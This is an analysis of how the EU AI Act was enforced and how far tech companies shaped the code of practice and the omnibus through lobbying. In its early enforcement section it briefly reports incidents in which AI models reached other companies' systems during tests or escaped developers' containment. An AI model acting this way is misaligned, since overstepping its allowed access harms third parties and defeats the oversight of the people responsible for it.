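Euronews reported in August 2025 that the Commission had said companies that didn't sign the code could expect more scrutiny. The first months of enforcement show little sign of this. Signatories and non-signatories have both received requests for information, and the first two companies reported to face formal proceedings are both signatories. Meta, which refused to sign, also had a hacking incident involving its models, according to Borak, but reports of the planned proceedings do not mention it.

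This does not mean that signing attracted the Commission's attention. There are several likelier explanations:

- OpenAI and Anthropic had serious incidents, disclosed them, and gave the Commission documents that it found inadequate.
- Most large Western developers are signatories. Of the eight whose decisions are described above (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Meta), seven signed the safety chapter. Two companies picked from the eight at random would both be signatories three times out of four: 7/8 × 6/7 = 3/4.
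- The two companies were early. Google, also a signatory, disclosed only in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test. The Commission may yet turn to Google or Meta.

Signing could still matter in the proceedings, because the European Commission promised to judge signatories mainly by whether they follow the code. Pandit recommended the same approach to Soares, since OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The code also covers models in development more clearly than the Act does, so a signatory can't easily say it never expected to manage risks at that stage.

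The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the courts decide that the Act does not cover models in testing, the Commission will be unable to fine a signatory for breaking its promises about them. If they decide that it does, the strength of a company's defence would depend on how closely it had followed the code.

Outsiders can tell little about how well signatories follow the code. OpenAI published its own account in July 2026, which covers its work on safety, security and transparency, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident the same month, and a company whose framework matches the code on paper can still fail to contain a model during a test. The AI Office has said that most relevant providers have signed the code and "are implementing" it, but it has not published a verdict on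 any of them.

The unredacted frameworks and the Model Reports are confidential, so outside raters have to rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. The AI Office has a similar problem, because much of what it receives is the company's own description of its work. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised this in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. According to Uuk's summary, the letter says the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computation and test results.

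Signatories may save some work by having a known format for answers and a seat in the Taskforce. However, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, have still received formal demands, and the code's terms include no promise that signatories would avoid them.

### Staffing and pace

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, she said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office can also draw on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel and on its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

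Forty people is a small number for the job. They have to read answers from dozens of companies, continue the technical dialogues and prepare possible evaluations of models that the developers' own, much larger teams struggle to contain. The panel's members can advise, but they have other jobs. The omnibus has also given the office more AI systems to supervise, without guaranteeing the extra posts the Commission thought it would need.

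Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". He wants the Commission to provide them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the first requests a necessary step but wrote that requests alone "are not enough to enforce the AI Act". The November letter likewise asked the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

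The Commission responds that the system works. In September, a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, in response to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of AI. That statement concerns the EU's legal powers, which most of the critics accept exist. They complain that the office has used only the mildest of them.

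The record only partly supports the critics. The office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, which is quick for a new regulator. It made no formal demands of OpenAI and Anthropic until October, but it had been collecting documents from them in the meantime, and a case based on a disputed reading of the Act needs careful preparation. Fines may take longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine in December 2025. At that pace, a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would come at the end of 2028.

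## Did firms hold a veto?

No company could stop the AI Act or the code by refusing consent. Meta rejected the code, and the Commission and the AI Board approved it two weeks later. Firms did soften parts of the code before it was final, and they helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk duties, although late standards and pressure from several governments also contributed. The duties for general-purpose models started on time.

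### What counts as a veto

In political science, a veto player is a person or body "whose agreement is required for the change of the status quo" (Tsebelis 2000, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*). In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree to a new law, so each is a veto player. The more veto players a system has, and the further apart their views, the harder it is to change anything.

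One of Tsebelis's examples is the EU. Until 1987 its governments decided by unanimity in practice, so each held a veto. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, which let the other governments outvote a reluctant one. Hundreds of laws for the single market followed.

The AI Act could change only if the Commission proposed an amendment and both Parliament and the Council accepted it. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) lists the steps that remained after the negotiators' deal in May: approval by the member states' ambassadors, a committee vote, a vote of the full Parliament and formal adoption by the Council. None of these steps required a company or trade association to agree.

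A veto would not have helped the companies that wanted a pause, because a veto only blocks changes, and by 2025 the law already set dates for its duties to begin. If Parliament and the Council had failed to agree on the omnibus, the high-risk duties would have begun in August 2026. The companies needed lawmakers to approve a change, which is a much weaker position than being able to block one.

The code is a less obvious case because it is voluntary. Tsebelis mainly counts parliaments, presidents and parties as veto players, but accepts that some countries have others, such as courts or influential ministers. A company might be an informal veto player if officials would not act without its agreement. Meta was not one, since the code went ahead without its signature. Nobody knows what would have happened if all the large developers had refused together. At most, they could have blocked the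 voluntary route, because the Commission could have imposed common rules instead. But the Commission wanted signatures, which gave the developers some bargaining power while the text was still open.

Firms had four weaker powers:

- **Shaping a text.** Google and Microsoft asked the drafters to move discrimination off the compulsory list of systemic risks, and the drafters did.
- **Delaying a rule.** The rule survives but starts later, as the high-risk duties will.
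- **Declining a voluntary scheme.** Meta's refusal changed how Meta has to show compliance and changed nothing for Google.
- **Withholding products.** Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU. This deprives customers and may worry governments, but the rule stays in force.

### Lobbying and the need for investment

Firms can influence governments without asking for anything. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) distinguishes lobbying and public campaigns from structural power, which comes from the effect of companies' investment decisions on the economy. For example, an official may soften a strict rule for fear that it will send a data centre to another continent, even if no company has lobbied against it. Political scientists usually contrast structural power with instrumental power, which companies exercise through deliberate acts such as lobbying.

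The idea of structural power, that firms can influence governments without threatening them, fits some of what happened. The Commission wanted Europe to catch up in AI, OpenAI was offering to help build computing centres there, and companies like Mirakl feared losing access to American models.

But firms also depend on states, which regulate the markets they need. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, argues that scholars of business power have neglected this dependence. He gives the example of the largest banks in the American market, which earn most of their money there and so depend on the American authorities. OpenAI similarly counts EU countries among its top markets, so carrying out a threat to leave would be expensive. Meta had warned that the code would throttle AI in Europe, yet it launched its Muse agent in the EU in December 2026 under the same Act.

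Nemitz and Oueslati describe a pattern in which companies complain about a rule and later comply with it. Google once said it could not handle requests to remove search results under the "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. A company's claim that a rule is unworkable is therefore a poor guide to whether it will leave the EU market.

### Demands and outcomes

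Several of the demands below come from lobby papers quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026). The demand for a longer labelling period appears in CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026), the trade association's response to the deal in May.

| Demand | Who asked | Who opposed it | Law or code in August 2026 | How much they got |
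|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not adopt the code as drafted in spring 2025 | US government | The Commission | Code approved, softer in some places and stricter in others | Little |
| Two-year pause for model duties | European business leaders; Meta wanted the whole Act paused | The Commission, 43 civil society organisations | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Nothing |
| Two-year pause for high-risk duties | European business leaders, Czechia | The same 43 organisations | Postponed by 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for products | Half to two thirds |
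| No compulsory outside risk assessment of models | An unsigned lobby paper close to developers' views | Stuart Russell and others | Outside evaluators compulsory, with exceptions | Part |
| Discrimination off the compulsory risk list | Google, Microsoft | Members of Parliament, Article 19 | Off the list, but companies must still consider it | Most |
| Lighter checks on datasets from third parties | The same lobby paper | Rights holders | No separate measure in the code | All |
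| Only "reasonable efforts" to respect copyright opt-outs | The same lobby paper | Rights holders | Signatories must obey robots.txt and other suitable signals | Nothing |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Access Now, Parliament and the Council | Registration stays, with less information | Little |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias in all systems and models | Google, the trade association ITI | Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl | Allowed where strictly necessary | Most |
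| Twelve extra months for marking and labelling AI output | CCIA Europe | Parliament and the Council | Four months, for marking by existing systems only | Little |

Counting the rows would be misleading because a pause in the model duties would have mattered far more to developers than lighter checks on datasets. The last column also depends on how much each group asked for, and a trade association that expects to bargain has a reason to demand two years when it would be satisfied with one.

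Still, firms' clearest successes concern particular passages of the code, where changing a few words could remove a little-known duty. They got little or nothing on the two largest questions for developers, whether there would be a code and when the model duties would start. The one clear success among the amendments to the law is the permission to use sensitive data to correct bias. Google asked for it to cover "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and it now does, under strict conditions.

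### Three explanations of the omnibus

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their analysis in January 2026, while Parliament and the Council were still working on the proposal. They compared eight changes in the wider package, which also covered data protection, with what companies and trade associations had asked for. Three concerned the AI Act: the delay, the end of registration for systems judged not high-risk, and the wider use of sensitive data. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven of the eight as closely aligned with the positions of large technology firms. The exception was a change to the rules on automated decisions, which the two groups attributed mainly to insurers.

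They also cited the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying, which by their count rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinational companies, puts the 2025 spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone at more than €35 million. SOMO sees the omnibus as the result of lobbying that continued after the AI Act became law. Businesses of all kinds planned to spend at least €381.7 million on lobbying the EU in 2026, up 7.8% in a year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips*.

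The Commission justified the omnibus by citing late standards, unprepared authorities and the need to make Europe more competitive. The late standards are a strong reason for the delay, but they don't explain the other changes. A company doesn't need a harmonised standard to enter its system in a database, so the proposal to drop that duty has to be justified by the money and effort it would save companies.

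Industry groups argue that they received too little. CCIA Europe called the delay the "bare minimum" and complained that the negotiators had rejected simplifications the Commission had proposed, including the one on registration. It also complained that companies had almost no time to comply with the labelling rules, overlooking the extra months for existing systems. Businesses outside technology were unhappy with simplification too. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the Commission's whole programme too slow and complicated.

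Some independent observers also thought the omnibus modest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had mainly given itself more time. But the consumer organisation BEUC said that the omnibus "rolls back key consumer protections", as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026).

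Complaints like these are weak evidence either way. Dür notes that groups may understate their influence to avoid provoking opponents, or exaggerate it to impress their members. In European trade policy, campaigners and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Dür treats influence as a causal relation between what a group wants and what happens. When officials do what a company asks, they may be responding to the company, responding to someone else, or doing what they had already decided to do. Influence is also easy to overlook, because a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. Developers who failed to get rid of outside evaluators, for example, may still have kept the requirement narrow.

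Dot Europe, whose members include large technology companies, wanted to exempt providers from registering a system if they could justify their judgment that it was not high-risk. The Commission proposed exactly that. The close match makes it plausible that Dot Europe influenced the proposal, though on a narrow point. But Parliament and the Council rejected the change, so persuading the Commission might not be enough to change the law.

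The Commission's proposal on the delay matched the associations' requests less closely. Responding to the Commission's call for evidence in the autumn of 2025, CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope asked for at least twelve months after standards or other guidance became available. The Commission proposed six months for sensitive uses and twelve for products. Poland and Virkkunen had already suggested similar ideas by early July, though Poland's drew partly on what businesses had told it.

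The method also favours finding matches. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl started with changes the Commission had proposed and looked for companies that wanted them, without separately listing the requests it had turned down. They also counted partial successes. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether, and Meta wanted to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act, both much more than the Commission proposed. An analysis that began with everything Meta had asked for would make its influence look smaller.

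The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a page collecting replies to the allegations, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft.

Large technology companies had exceptional access to EU decision-makers. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of meetings since the 2024 European elections, in which Google had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company. SOMO reports that large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day in the first half of 2025, most often about AI.

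Such records show who attended meetings, but rarely what changed afterwards. Apple, which came second, was also in dispute with the EU over the Digital Markets Act, so many of its meetings may have had nothing to do with AI. Access can also fail to get a firm what it wants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl count 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of Parliament in the current term, compared with one in the previous term, and say the omnibus was a priority in those meetings. Parliament still helped to restore the registration duty.

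Companies campaigned for a delay in the summer of 2025, and the Commission proposed one in November. But the standards were late, which would have put pressure on the Commission even without a campaign, so the order of events doesn't show whether the campaign led to the proposal.

SOMO traces industry's influence back to 2018, when the Commission appointed an expert group on AI. It says that 37 of the group's 56 members represented the technology industry, and argues that the group helped to steer the EU towards treating AI as a matter of product safety, with industry-dominated bodies writing the standards. If so, companies had contributed to the dependence on standards that later justified the delay. But the EU already regulated many products this way, and the Commission might have chosen the same approach with a different expert group.

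SOMO is less convincing on general-purpose models. It says that France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation through codes of conduct in 2023 and that their version prevailed, but the Act's duties for model providers are binding.

Dür recommends combining methods because each has weaknesses. Tracing a decision step by step would be the most useful here, but it requires internal documents that show why officials changed a text, and these are scarce. On the available evidence, lobbying probably helped put some smaller changes into the Commission's proposal, particularly on registration and sensitive data. The high-risk delay had so many other causes that it might well have happened, perhaps in a shorter form, without pressure from the large developers.

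### Where firms did better and worse

Business often loses in EU lawmaking. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined 70 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010, covering 112 disputed issues and the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other groups. Outcomes tended to be closer to what citizen groups wanted than to what business wanted. Business did better when conflict was low or Parliament's role was limited.

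Their explanation depends on who wants change. Most of the proposals they studied added regulation, which business opposed and citizen groups supported, and the Commission usually proposes only what it thinks can pass. In the omnibus, business wanted change and civil society defended the existing law. On this reasoning, companies should have done better than usual once the Commission took up their cause, and they did win the delay. They should also have lost ground when Parliament and the public became involved, as they did on registration, AI literacy and the new ban on "nudification" tools. The later start dates that Parliament and the Council fixed don't fit this pattern.

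The same reasoning helps explain why developers had more influence over the code than over the law. Parliament had no vote on the code, so its technical wording was relatively easy to influence, and developers could refuse to sign it. Refusing to sign gave them no leverage over duties that were already law. Their results within the code were more mixed on copyright, where authors and publishers fought hard.

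The case for delay was also weaker for models than for high-risk systems, because models already had a code and a regulator. The high-risk rules applied to far more companies, including banks and hospital suppliers, which could ask for more time without seeming to speak for Silicon Valley companies.

Companies that use AI therefore gained more time than developers of general-purpose models, whose main gain from the omnibus was a single supervisor for products built on their own models. But gains varied among the companies that use AI. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the decision to free machinery makers from complying directly with both the Act and machinery safety law. The association, which represents the digital industry, estimated that this would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Makers of medical devices did not get the same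 relief they wanted, although DIGITALEUROPE says that 95% of them are small or medium-sized companies and that the Commission had proposed a solution in December.

Government support mattered most when the governments could vote on the outcome. Meta rejected the code and xAI rejected part of it, but each acted alone and neither stopped it. The US government also objected to the code and could threaten tariffs, but it had no seat in the Council, unlike Czechia, Denmark and the other member states that wanted to delay the high-risk rules.

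The data protection half of the digital omnibus, which the EU handled separately, shows how much can depend on member states. In early 2026, while Cyprus chaired the Council, governments began removing some of the Commission's most far-reaching proposals. In *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, Duffy (2026) published an email from March in which Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, asked a Danish official whether they could discuss the removals. In October, with Ireland in the chair and Germany's support, the Council adopted a position that restored many of the proposals. Duffy attributes the reversal to a lobbying campaign. The email shows that Meta was worried and knew whom to ask, but not that the Danish official acted on the request.
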